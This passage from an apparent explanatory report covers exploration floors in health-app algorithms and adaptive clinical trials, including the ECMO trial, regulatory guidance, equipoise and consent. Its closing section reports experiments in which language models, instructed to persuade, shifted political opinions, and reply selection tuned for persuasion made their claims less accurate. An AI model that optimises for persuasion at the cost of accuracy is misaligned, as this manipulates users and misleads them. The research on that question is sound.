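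HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves each used one range of probabilities for the whole trial, apart from first-week settings, software faults and mid-course changes for a few users. No trial described here, including PEARL, assigned some participants a low floor and others a high one. These trials show that algorithms with floors can run in ordinary life and produce usable evidence, but they don't show that a floor of 0.2 was better than 0.1, or that participants would have walked or brushed less under either.

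Randomizing the floor would be simple, but detecting its effect on steps would take a very large trial. Suppose perfect personalization would add 200 steps a day compared with flipping a coin. With two options, a floor of 0.1 keeps 160 of those steps and a floor of 0.2 keeps 120, so the trial would have to detect a difference of 40. PEARL had about 1,950 people per comparison group, and its standard error in the second month was 83 steps. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 40 would require a standard error of about 14, and so roughly 65,000 people per group. A smaller trial might succeed if it counted how many people mute or delete the app, provided the floor affects people's patience more than it affects their steps.

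## Drug and device trials that shift patients toward the better treatment

Thompson sampling began in 1933, when William Thompson suggested that doctors comparing two treatments should give more patients the one that looked better so far. Statisticians call this *response-adaptive randomization*, meaning that a new patient's chance of getting each treatment depends on how earlier patients did. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the decades of theory that followed and found that few trials had used the method. Much of the reason it was so rarely used is a trial with 12 babies.

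### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over from failing lungs by adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. In 1985, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan compared it with conventional treatment in critically ill newborns, using the *randomized play-the-winner* rule. The rule works like drawing balls from an urn, which in the simplest version starts with one ball for each treatment. For each patient, the team draws a ball, gives that treatment and puts the ball back. If the patient does well, they add another ball for the same treatment. If the patient does badly, they add one for the other.

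This rule sets no minimum probability for either treatment. If every baby on ECMO survived and every baby on conventional treatment died, each outcome would add an ECMO ball, and the chance of getting conventional treatment would fall from 1/2 for the first baby to 1/13 for the twelfth. On average, about two of the 12 babies would get conventional treatment, but in nearly a third of such trials, at most one would.

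Only one baby in Bartlett's trial received conventional treatment. That baby died, and all 11 babies on ECMO survived. The result is good evidence that babies on ECMO usually lived, but very weak evidence about conventional treatment. Even if conventional treatment saved 80% of such babies, a single control baby would have a 20% chance of dying.

Critics weren't persuaded, and a team in Boston ran a second trial, published in 1989. It randomized babies evenly until four had died on one of the treatments, then gave the other treatment to everyone who followed. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of 29 babies survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. *Pediatric ECMO Research* mentions disputes about how both teams randomized babies and obtained consent. In the 1990s, a British trial randomized newborns either to referral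 to one of five ECMO centers or to conventional care. A Cochrane review later pooled four trials and found that with ECMO, 77% of babies survived to leave hospital, compared with 44% without it.

So the 1985 trial had favored the better treatment, but people were convinced only after further randomized trials and more deaths on conventional treatment. A floor alone wouldn't have prevented this. With 12 babies, a floor of 0.2 guarantees an average of only 2.4 on conventional treatment, so the trial also needed to be larger.

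### Remedies that work like floors

Response-adaptive randomization was rare for the next 20 years. One exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn rule, but only after an initial *burn-in* period to avoid having too few control patients. A burn-in guarantees a minimum number of patients on each treatment, but those patients all join early in the trial.

Another remedy is to damp the shift. Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed a rule in 2007 that starts from the Thompson sampling probability *P* that the new treatment is better, and assigns it with probability

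*P<sup>c</sup>* / (*P<sup>c</sup>* + (1 − *P*)*<sup>c</sup>*).

Setting *c* = 1 gives Thompson sampling, and *c* = 0 assigns patients by a fair coin flip. Thall and Wathen suggested either keeping *c* at 1/2 throughout or raising it steadily from 0 to 1/2 as patients enroll.

| Probability that the new treatment is better | *c* = 1/2 | Rising *c*, a tenth of the way through | Rising *c*, halfway through |
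|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The rising version hardly reacts to early results, which are the most likely to be flukes. But damping doesn't guarantee either treatment a minimum probability. With *c* = 1/2 and a *P* of 0.999, the other treatment gets only 3% of patients, and stronger evidence reduces that share further.

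Capping the probabilities guarantees a minimum, and it is the same operation as clipping in a health app. Robertson and colleagues explain that ordinary statistical tests work in large trials if each treatment's share of patients settles at a fixed value strictly between 0 and 1. They suggest clipping as a simple fix for rules that would otherwise let a share reach 0 or 1. But this fix doesn't always work for Thompson sampling, because its shares don't settle when two treatments are equally good, even with clipping.

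Trials with several new treatments can protect only the control group from receiving too few patients. The best-known recent trials to use Bayesian adaptive randomization, I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP, each test several treatments. I-SPY 2 matches breast cancer drugs to patients' biomarkers, and REMAP-CAP tests treatments for pneumonia and, later, COVID-19. Every new treatment is compared with the control, so a control patient contributes more to the analysis than a patient on any one new drug. A hypothetical trial with 500 patients, four new treatments and a control shows how much this matters.

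| Design | Control patients | Patients on the leading treatment | Variance of the comparison, relative to equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Shifted, control unprotected | 25 | 300 | 2.2 |
| Shifted, control kept at 30% | 150 | 250 | 0.5 |

If the control group's share of patients is fixed, shifting other patients toward the leading treatment makes its comparison with the control more precise than equal allocation would, because those patients come from the treatments that are doing badly. If the control group's share isn't fixed, the same kind of shift more than doubles the variance. A trial with only two groups can't shift patients while protecting the control group, because fixing one group's share also fixes the other's.

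### When the patients change along with the odds

Many trials recruit for years, during which the patients or their background care may change. If the allocation also changes, the two treatment groups will contain different mixtures of early and late patients.

Suppose a new treatment is no better than the control. In the first year, 40% of patients recover on either one. In the second year, nursing care improves and 60% recover on either one. The trial enrolls 200 patients a year and splits them evenly at first, but the new treatment does better early on by chance, so the trial assigns it 80% of patients in the second year.

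| | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 of 100 recover | 40 of 100 recover |
| Year 2 | 96 of 160 recover | 24 of 40 recover |
| Total | 136 of 260 (52%) | 64 of 140 (46%) |

The new treatment appears nearly 7 percentage points better only because more of its patients came in the good year. With this allocation, an ordinary test at the 5% level would find a significant difference in about 24% of trials, even without counting the lucky early results that caused the shift.

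Comparing patients only with others from the same year removes the bias, since the difference within each year is zero. The 20% floor makes this comparison possible in year two. If every second-year patient had received the new treatment, the apparent advantage would have been 13 points, and there would have been no second-year controls to reveal the bias. This can happen when a burn-in is followed by unrestricted adaptation. The analysis by year loses some precision. By the *p*(1 − *p*) calculation, the trial gives 82% of the information that an even split throughout would have given.

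Protecting the control group's share of patients only partly helps if the analyst ignores time. Suppose a trial with the same change in nursing care tests two new treatments, A and B, which are both as good as the control. The control gets 80 of the 200 patients each year. A and B get 60 each in the first year, then 110 and 10 in the second. The overall recovery rates are 50% for the control, 53% for A and 43% for B. The control patients are split evenly between the years, but most of A's patients came in the second year, when recovery was more common, and most of B's came in the first. Analysis by year corrects all three comparisons, though 10 second-year patients on B are too few to show much about whether B became more useful later.

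When an algorithm updates after every patient, there are no periods with fixed allocation probabilities to compare. A *re-randomization test* can be used instead. It keeps the patients and their outcomes in their real order, reruns the allocation rule thousands of times, and counts how often the reruns produce a difference as large as the real one. In the example with two groups, the reruns would also tend to show better results for whichever treatment got more patients in the second year, so a 7-point gap would not be unusual. Robertson and colleagues note that the test protects against unknown time trends but can have less power than standard tests, especially when the allocation probabilities vary a lot.

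### How much patients gain, and at what risk

Opponents of response-adaptive randomization think its benefits to patients are too small to justify these problems. Michael Proschan and Scott Evans wrote in 2020 that it causes "numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits". In simulations in 2011, Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin found that it needed more patients than equal randomization to reach the same power, in trials with two groups and with four. Thall, who had helped invent the damped rule, later turned against the whole approach. He and his colleagues found that in a trial with up to 200 patients, Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of assigning at least 20 more patients to the inferior treatment than to the better one.

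Robertson and colleagues respond that these critics mostly tested Thompson sampling and damped versions of it, and that other rules behave differently. They simulated trials with 200 patients in which the control worked for 25% of patients and the new treatment for 35%.

| Rule | Average successes | Better minus inferior group size (95% range) | Chance that the inferior group is larger by more than 20 |
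|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 60 | −28 to 28 | 6.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | −182 to 190 | 13.7% |
| Damped, *c* = 1/2 | 64 | −90 to 174 | 8.5% |
| Damped, rising *c* | 63 | −28 to 122 | 3.8% |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 61 | −10 to 46 | 0.3% |
| Always the better treatment | 70 | 200 | 0% |

Thompson sampling achieved half of the possible gain over a coin flip, but in the worst 2.5% of trials it gave the inferior treatment to at least 191 of the 200 patients. If each treatment had a minimum probability of 0.2, an algorithm that favored the inferior one throughout would give it to at most about 160 patients on average.

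The risk of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment also depends on how different the treatments are. When the new treatment worked for more than about 40% of patients, a fair coin was more likely to produce such an imbalance than any of the adaptive rules tested. These imbalances are therefore most common when the treatments are nearly equal and the mistake does least harm. That is a fair defense of how adaptive rules perform on average, but it doesn't help much if the outcome is death and a difference of 10 percentage points counts as small.

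The doubly adaptive biased coin looks safest in the table, and it also roughly preserves power. It aims for a ratio that minimizes the expected number of failures for a given precision, which means giving the better treatment a share of

√*p*<sub>1</sub> / (√*p*<sub>0</sub> + √*p*<sub>1</sub>),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the two success rates. For 35% and 25%, the share is 54%. So the rule is safe because it barely shifts anyone, and it gains about one success per 200 patients. If the trial aimed for maximum power instead, it could even have to favor the inferior treatment. With success rates of 90% and 70%, the most powerful split gives about 60% of patients the treatment that works less often, because its outcomes are more variable.

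With two treatments, both sides are largely right about the rules they have in mind. A strong shift toward the better treatment helps more patients but weakens the comparison, and one mild enough to preserve power helps them little. The same conflict appears in larger trials. With equal randomization, a trial of these two treatments needs about 654 patients for 80% power, and 327 of them get the inferior treatment. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations of that size, Thompson sampling gave the inferior treatment to only about 97 patients on average, and successes rose from 196 to 220. But a split that uneven provides about half as much information as an equal one. Making up the loss at the same split would take roughly 1,300 patients. About 190 of them would get the inferior treatment, still fewer than 327, but everyone outside the trial would wait about twice as long for the answer.

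The case for adapting is stronger when a trial compares several treatments. Robertson and colleagues cite two simulation studies in which Bayesian adaptive randomization had more power than designs that drop treatments in stages, provided that only one treatment worked. Other simulations of trials with several treatments had the opposite result, so the comparison depends on the randomization rule and on how the trial handles its control group.

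Stopping a trial early also spares patients the inferior treatment, without changing anyone's odds of getting either treatment while the trial runs. In an example from the 2019 guidance on adaptive designs by the FDA, the US drug regulator, a trial with 90% power has one planned look at the data halfway through, with a strict threshold for stopping. This reduces the expected number of patients by about 15% if the treatment works as well as hoped. In a trial of 654 patients, that reduction would spare about 49 people the inferior treatment. Thompson sampling spares more people in the simulation above, but it also loses much more information.

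### What regulators accept

The same guidance permits response-adaptive randomization but calls the arguments for it controversial. It states that adapting the allocation doesn't generally increase false positives if the analysis accounts for the design, and that the method works best when outcomes arrive quickly.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a newer draft guideline on trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, is more cautious about response-adaptive randomization. It describes bias from time trends as perhaps the method's most concerning problem, and says that anyone proposing the method should explain how they will deal with that bias. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed the draft for consultation in June 2025. The FDA published it that September as a draft not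 yet for implementation.

One solution the draft accepts is to change the allocation only once or a few times and combine the results from each stage using weights fixed in advance. In the nursing care example, this would mean estimating the effect separately for each year and averaging the two estimates. The draft also discourages deterministic rules, under which staff could predict the next patient's treatment. Even with a randomized rule, someone who learns that the odds have moved to 80:20 can infer which treatment is ahead.

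E20 also warns that an algorithm adapting only to effectiveness may assign too few patients to a treatment that works slightly less well but is much safer. The trial then cannot show that the safer treatment was the better choice overall. An app that learns only from step counts could likewise send a gentler style of prompt too rarely to show that it was better overall.

Companies have objected to the draft's tone. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports complaints that the draft demands more justification for adaptive designs than for conventional ones. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials and so has a stake in the outcome, argues that E20 should compare good adaptive designs with good conventional ones instead of suggesting that adaptation tends to produce less information.

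The FDA has become more open to Bayesian statistics, the framework behind Thompson sampling. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, mainly covers Bayesian analysis of a trial's primary conclusion, but notes that Bayesian calculations can also govern how a trial adapts. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that a company and the FDA may agree to judge some designs by measures such as the probability of a correct decision, without tuning them to a fixed false positive rate.

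This makes adaptive trials easier to analyze but doesn't remove the bias that drift causes. A Bayesian model that ignored the change in nursing care would also find an advantage of about 7 points. The model has to include time, as in two cancer trials the FDA describes, GBM AGILE and Precision Promise. Their proposed analyses supplement the current control group with patients who joined earlier, and use a model to try to account for changes in outcomes between the periods.

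### One allocation per patient, or hundreds

In a drug trial, a floor of 0.2 means that at least one patient in five, on average, gets the treatment that looks worse, and that patient bears the whole loss. If the outcome is survival, nothing later in the trial can make up for that loss. In a micro-randomized trial with 210 decision points, the same floor spreads the loss over everyone. If sending a prompt is always the better choice, each participant misses about 42 prompts, and nearly all of them miss between 30 and 54. A participant who misses a prompt one day can still get one the next. This is a strong reason to tolerate higher floors for prompts than for treatments like ECMO, though whether it's right to give anyone the option that looks worse is both an ethical and a statistical question.

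Repeated decisions also make it easier to account for changes over time. If people walk less as a 90-day trial goes on while the algorithm prompts them more often, a simple comparison of average step counts would make prompts look harmful. But each participant has decisions with and without a prompt in every part of the trial, and the app records the probability of prompting at each decision, so an analyst can use those probabilities to weight or center the data. A drug trial yields one outcome per patient, sometimes months later, and its analysts have to compare different patients.

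The advantage of repetition disappears if a single prompt can do lasting harm. If a message leads someone to skip a necessary dose of insulin, the next 200 decisions can't make up for the harm, so the drug trial is the better model for that choice.

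## Is it right to give someone the option that looks worse? Arguments and attitude studies

The ethical case for a floor rests on the moral premise that researchers may ask people to accept small losses for a good enough reason, if those people agree. Four factual premises supply the reasons, which differ in who benefits.

| Factual premise | Who benefits from the floor |
|---|---|
| Early estimates are often wrong, and an algorithm that stops exploring can't correct them | The participant, if enough decisions remain |
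| A person's response to an option changes over time | The participant |
| An algorithm that has settled on one option may deny people help that would now work, or keep prompting people who have had enough | The participant |
| Sound evidence leads to better apps | Later users, and perhaps none of the participants |

Trial papers mostly give scientific reasons for keeping minimum exploration probabilities. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, list the restrictions that the Oralytics team placed on its toothbrushing algorithm. To protect participants, the team set limits for too many and too few prompts, and staff checked each person's count every day, but the team kept probabilities away from 0 and 1 to give later analyses enough power. Li and colleagues warn that an algorithm may overreact to early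 data and drop an option too soon, mainly because this spoils the estimate of the option's effect. Greenewald and colleagues are an exception, because they defended clipping partly on the basis of how users experience an app that always does the same thing.

Separate safety limits make sense because a floor gives people only limited protection. With five decision points a day and a minimum probability of 0.2 of sending nothing at each, someone whose algorithm always favors prompting will get all five prompts on about a third of days (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). A limit of three prompts a day would prevent that.

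The case against floors is that they deliberately give someone the option that looks worse, at a known rate, even when the evidence clearly favors the other option for that person in that situation. People expect a coach or a doctor to do what seems best for them. A doctor who was nearly certain that one drug was better but still rolled a ten-sided die to decide which to prescribe would be betraying the patient. Clipping also applies the same floor however strong the evidence is. With a floor of 0.1, someone gets the worse-looking option 10% of the time whether the estimated probability that the other option is better is 91% or 99.99%.

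### Whose uncertainty counts

The standard position in medical ethics is that doctors may randomize patients when there is *equipoise*, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. On one view, associated with Charles Fried's work in the 1970s, the individual doctor has to be uncertain. Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this requirement is too fragile, since a doctor's opinion can change after a few cases, and that it's enough if the community of experts is divided.

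In an app, the closest equivalent to an individual doctor's opinion is the algorithm's estimate of the probability that one option is better. A strict version of individual equipoise would allow randomization only when that probability is close to 50%. It would therefore rule out ordinary Thompson sampling when the probability is 80%, as well as a minimum exploration probability when it is 99%, and almost no adaptive trial could satisfy it.

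Community equipoise allows much more exploration. Unfinished data from one trial seldom settle a disagreement among experts, so a floor can be legitimate even when the algorithm's estimates strongly favor one option. But a personalizing algorithm also makes predictions on which experts have no view, such as whether a particular man will go for a walk if his phone prompts him on a rainy evening. Experts will never reach a consensus about him, so under this standard his floor could stay in place forever. Community equipoise works for the question of whether prompts help people like him, which a trial can settle.

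Supporters of response-adaptive randomization say that it fits equipoise better than an even split does, because fewer patients get the inferior treatment. In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?* (2015), Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman concluded that this advantage doesn't hold up in two-group trials or early-phase research, and that an even split is normally the most efficient. A similar objection can be made to an app that prompts with probability 0.9. A 50:50 split would resolve real uncertainty sooner, and if there is no real uncertainty, the app shouldn't give people the worse option even at one decision in ten.

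This dilemma is convincing for a treatment like ECMO, but it assumes that every loss is serious enough to require equipoise. Researchers regularly ask volunteers to fill in long questionnaires or give an extra blood sample, which burdens the volunteers and brings them no benefit. Nobody demands that experts be divided over whether volunteers are better off giving the sample, because the volunteers agree to it and the burden is small. Missing a walking prompt seems to be a similarly small loss.

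### Small risks, and consent to them

If so, the defense of a floor depends on how small the risk is and whether people have agreed to it. Under US research rules, a risk is minimal if it's no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations. One unneeded prompt to stretch easily qualifies. Cases are harder when small burdens add up, as they may over a year of unneeded prompts, or when the average risk is low but some people are vulnerable. A diet app's reminder to eat less is harmless to most users but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

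Consent has to cover what the floor does. An honest explanation might say, "This app learns what works for you, but at least one time in ten it will do something else on purpose." Without this explanation, many people will assume that the app always does what it has learned works for them. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* surveyed adolescent men who have sex with men about trials of HIV-prevention drugs. A little over half thought that randomization was a fair way to assign people, yet 60% believed that the researcher would assign them according to what was best for their health. Researchers call this confusion of research with care a *therapeutic misconception*. The mistake is even easier to make about an app advertised as personalized, because most of its choices are meant to suit the user.

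In *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, a vignette experiment, patients were less willing to join a study whose description expressed equipoise (uncertainty about which treatment is better), while random allocation made no clear difference. Honest recruitment may therefore put some people off, and a team should plan for that instead of leaving out the statement of equipoise.

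An app can't ask permission before each random choice, since the question would be an interruption. Some drug trials seek consent only after randomizing people. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that the public generally accepted this, though fewer people felt comfortable with it in some situations, and the treatment in the scenarios was only a common food supplement. A health app would do better to ask for consent at the start, offer a setting that turns off exploration but leaves the rest of the app working, and ask again if the floor will continue after the trial. The evidence would then come only from people who left exploration on, which may bias it.

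According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms that run A/B tests (randomized comparisons of two versions) don't ask users for consent and rarely tell them about the tests. The risk is usually minimal, but for sensitive topics or potentially manipulative messages, the overview suggests moving the test to a website that researchers control, where they can get consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

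### A floor of 0.1 when the algorithm is 99% sure

A walking app's algorithm might calculate a 99% probability that a prompt helps a particular participant. As in the earlier example, a prompt raises this person's chance of a walk by 0.2 if the algorithm is right, and lowers it by the same amount if the algorithm is wrong. The trial has 450 decision points over 90 days, like HeartSteps V2.

With a floor of 0.1 on the probability of silence, the app withholds about 45 prompts, and the participant takes 9 fewer walks out of roughly 225. Without a floor, a participant whose app always prompted would lose 90 walks if the algorithm were wrong, but the chance of that is 1%, so the expected loss is 0.9 walks, a tenth of the loss from the floor. Even if the floor exposed an error on the first day, the participant would still lose 9 walks, because the app would have to keep sending some useless prompts.

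Under these assumptions, a floor's benefits outweigh its losses within the trial only if the chance that the algorithm favors the wrong option is higher than the floor. "Early estimates are often wrong" is therefore a weak argument for a floor when the algorithm gives one option a 99% chance of being better, and Thompson sampling already explores more when the evidence is thin. But the 99% depends on the algorithm having the right model of the person, and on the person staying the same. Given how fast the effect faded in HeartSteps V1, a 10% chance of a lasting change is believable within a few months, but much less so within two weeks.

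If no such change is likely, about eight of the nine walks are a contribution to other people. That seems reasonable to ask of someone who has agreed to it, in a trial that will use the data. It's less reasonable if nobody plans to analyze the data. The reverse case is a little worse for the participant. If the algorithm calculates a 99% probability that prompts are useless, the participant still gets about 45 of them because of the floor, or one every other day, though they can mute the app.

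A stopping rule limits how long people keep getting the option that looks worse. The team could remove the floor once its planned analysis has answered the main question. Removing it when the algorithm first gives one option a 99% probability of being better would be less reliable. Even when two options are equally good, that probability is above 99% or below 1% in about 2% of Thompson sampling runs at any given moment, and an app that checks every night has many chances to stop by mistake. A few planned looks with a strict threshold, as in drug trials, would be safer. But a stopping rule suits only a floor meant to gather evidence. If the floor is there because people change, that reason still applies after the main question is answered, and the floor has to be justified by its benefit to the participant.

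Suppose that the user of a mental health app writes about wanting to die. The app can offer to connect them to a crisis counselor or suggest a breathing exercise, and the algorithm estimates a 99% chance that the counselor is better. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 1% of people offered the counselor attempt suicide, compared with 2% of those offered only the exercise. For every 1,000 people in this situation, a floor of 0.1 would give the exercise to 100 and cause one additional attempt. A trial at that floor would need about 16,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would give the exercise to about 1,600 of them, and 16 more people would attempt suicide, even though the team already had good reason to believe that the counselor was better.

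Most of the replies fail here. The risk isn't minimal. Someone in crisis can't weigh up an experiment, and ticking a box about personalized messages months earlier doesn't amount to agreement. A later decision can't make up for the loss, and a stopping rule comes too late for those already harmed. Removing the floor isn't enough, because Thompson sampling alone would still give the exercise to one person in a hundred. Restricting the permitted options so that the exercise can never replace the counselor works. Trella and colleagues mention this kind of restriction for trials of actions that may have side effects, such as giving a drug.

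Researchers can still study the subject under that restriction. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* concerns a trial in Pakistan that randomized young people at risk of self-harm and suicide to usual treatment, with or without a talking therapy. Individual clinicians in the trial had preferences, so the survey set out to measure whether they were uncertain *as a group*. If experts disagree about two ways of wording an offer of help, a supervised trial can compare them while everyone still gets the offer. Experts shouldn't treat the algorithm's 99% as enough by itself to settle the disagreement, because its reward is probably something like whether the person tapped the message.

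Restricting the options during a crisis also depends on the app detecting the crisis. If it doesn't, the ordinary coaching algorithm still chooses what the person gets, and its minimum exploration probabilities still apply. A team should therefore check whether each ordinary option would be tolerable if the app had badly misjudged the person's situation.

### When one option carries more burden

The floor can differ between options. Li and colleagues suggest that where interventions differ in burden or risk, a team can prioritize either safety or learning. One way to do this is to set the floors so that each causes the same expected harm. If an unneeded prompt is four times as bad for people as a missed one, a floor of 0.2 on silence would match a floor of 0.05 on prompts.

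The lower floor slows learning about the people who get few prompts. If the algorithm detects changes as quickly as in the earlier example of switching options, someone who has tired of prompts starts getting fewer after about 10 days, while someone who would now welcome them waits about 40 days to get more. That is a defensible choice for an app that interrupts people at work, but it would be a poor one for an app that reminds people to take essential medicine. There, sending no reminder is the riskier option, so it should have the lower floor, perhaps zero.

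An option that risks serious harm shouldn't be in the permitted set, because even a very small floor could injure many people. For example, an app might suggest hard exercise to people with undiagnosed heart disease, and seriously injure one person in every 1,000 times it does so. With 10,000 users, five decisions a day and a floor of only 0.01, the app would use that option 500 times a day and injure someone every two days on average.

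### Who bears the burden of exploration

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), by Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas and colleagues, examines systems that design and run experiments on their users without a person approving each one. They wrote that such systems were already operating on a massive scale and raised questions about effects on users that common safeguards don't easily address, including who bears the burden when a system explores.

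People in small groups can receive the inferior option more often. Suppose an app learns separately for 900 office workers and 100 night-shift workers, and needs to try the inferior option 50 times in each group before it settles on the better one. That is about one try for every 18 office workers, but one for every two night-shift workers. Pooling the groups would spread the tries more evenly, but it might give night-shift workers a schedule that suits people who work days.

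A floor adds the same share of forced choices for everyone, whatever the size of their group. But the people for whom the favored option works best lose the most from a floor, and they are often the ones who most need that option. The average loss can look trivial even when a few participants bear most of it, so a team should check the predicted loss for the worst-off participants as well as the mean.

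### What people think of experiments

Psychologists have argued since 2019 about whether people accept being randomized. That year, *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues) reported 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of steps that prevent deadly infections. The director either prints the list on every doctor's badge, hangs it as a poster in every room, or runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to one or the other. The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

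Similar but mostly smaller gaps appeared for genetic testing, self-driving cars, retirement plans and three other topics, but not for basic income. Education and scientific literacy explained almost none of the variation, and clinicians objected as strongly as laypeople. Some of the reasons people gave are hard to defend. In the studies whose comments Meyer and colleagues coded, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone did, although that policy was equally untested and the story didn't mention consent either.

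*Critical Condition* (2020), by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, had reached the opposite conclusion. In its six studies, people found a company's experiment at least as acceptable as the worst policy it contained, even if the experiment involved deception or unequal outcomes. *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), by the same researchers, explains how people could find an experiment less acceptable than its worst policy without disliking experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert containing only one of them is a problem for 30%, but a random choice between the two desserts is a problem for 60%.

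The retirement study fits this explanation well. Each policy drew objections from 19.4% of the people who rated it. If different people objected to each policy, about 39% would dislike at least one of the two, which is close to the 36.8% who objected to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed the seven non-hospital scenarios, pairing ratings to estimate how each person would rate their least-liked policy. These estimates averaged 3.44, close to the experiment's average of 3.48. The researchers criticized the infection study for a different reason, which is that only the director who experiments knowingly withholds one of two life-saving measures.

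Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate all three decisions, so the ratings could be compared directly.

| Scenario | Average rating of own least-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
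| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment below the policy they liked least, which the dessert argument can't explain. For the blood pressure drugs, a majority thought the experiment was the best of the three decisions, but a large minority thought it was the worst.

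Replications have given mixed results. Nina Mažar and two colleagues ran seven studies for *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), varying the wording and recruiting in several Western countries. Experiment aversion appeared only in the exact replication, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the other six studies changed many things at once, including how many questions participants answered and how many hospitals they judged, so nobody can tell which change mattered or whether participants stopped paying attention.

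*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, by Vogt, Heck and colleagues, found the effect again in most scenarios. It had the largest sample of the later studies, with 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople surveyed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28–57% rated the experiment below their least-liked option and 6–35% rated it above their favorite. Aversion was weakest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where it was obvious that nobody yet knew what worked.

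People also answer differently when their choice could take effect. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways of encouraging low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Asked which course was morally most appropriate, 39% picked an experiment. In a second study, 500 people voted knowing that one randomly drawn vote might decide what happened to 200 real households, and 72% voted for the experiment. So did 67% of 75 policymakers and practitioners. These voters were choosing an experiment on other people, and they could earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want data. However, raising the chance of this from 10% to 90% made no clear difference to how they voted.

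None of these studies described a floor. In their scenarios, the decision-maker doesn't yet know which option is better, whereas a floor keeps randomizing even after the algorithm strongly favors one. Meyer and colleagues consider it legitimate to object to giving people a treatment already known to be inferior. The findings are more useful for deciding how to explain a floor. "We check now and then whether this still works for you" gives users a reason that concerns them, and the COVID-19 results suggest that people accept experiments more readily when the uncertainty is plain. But that explanation is honest only if the algorithm uses the checks to change what it does for that person. If the floor is there to give researchers data, users should be told that instead.

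## Experiments and deployment records on AI systems that influence people

The learning algorithms in health apps choose among a few prompts that designers wrote in advance. A chatbot writes a new message each time and can continue as long as the user keeps replying, so it may influence people in ways that nobody planned. Most of what researchers know about the size of that influence comes from short randomized experiments. Companies hold far larger records of everyday use, but these are hard to interpret because users decide how long to chat and what to chat about.

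### Political persuasion

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

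The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies for each conversation, so they could measure which ones worked. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person's opinions and background added only 0.4 points. So most of the influence didn't come from personalization, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

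The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the last of four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7. When the researchers limited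 AI to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Its advantage in changing opinions therefore probably comes from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes.

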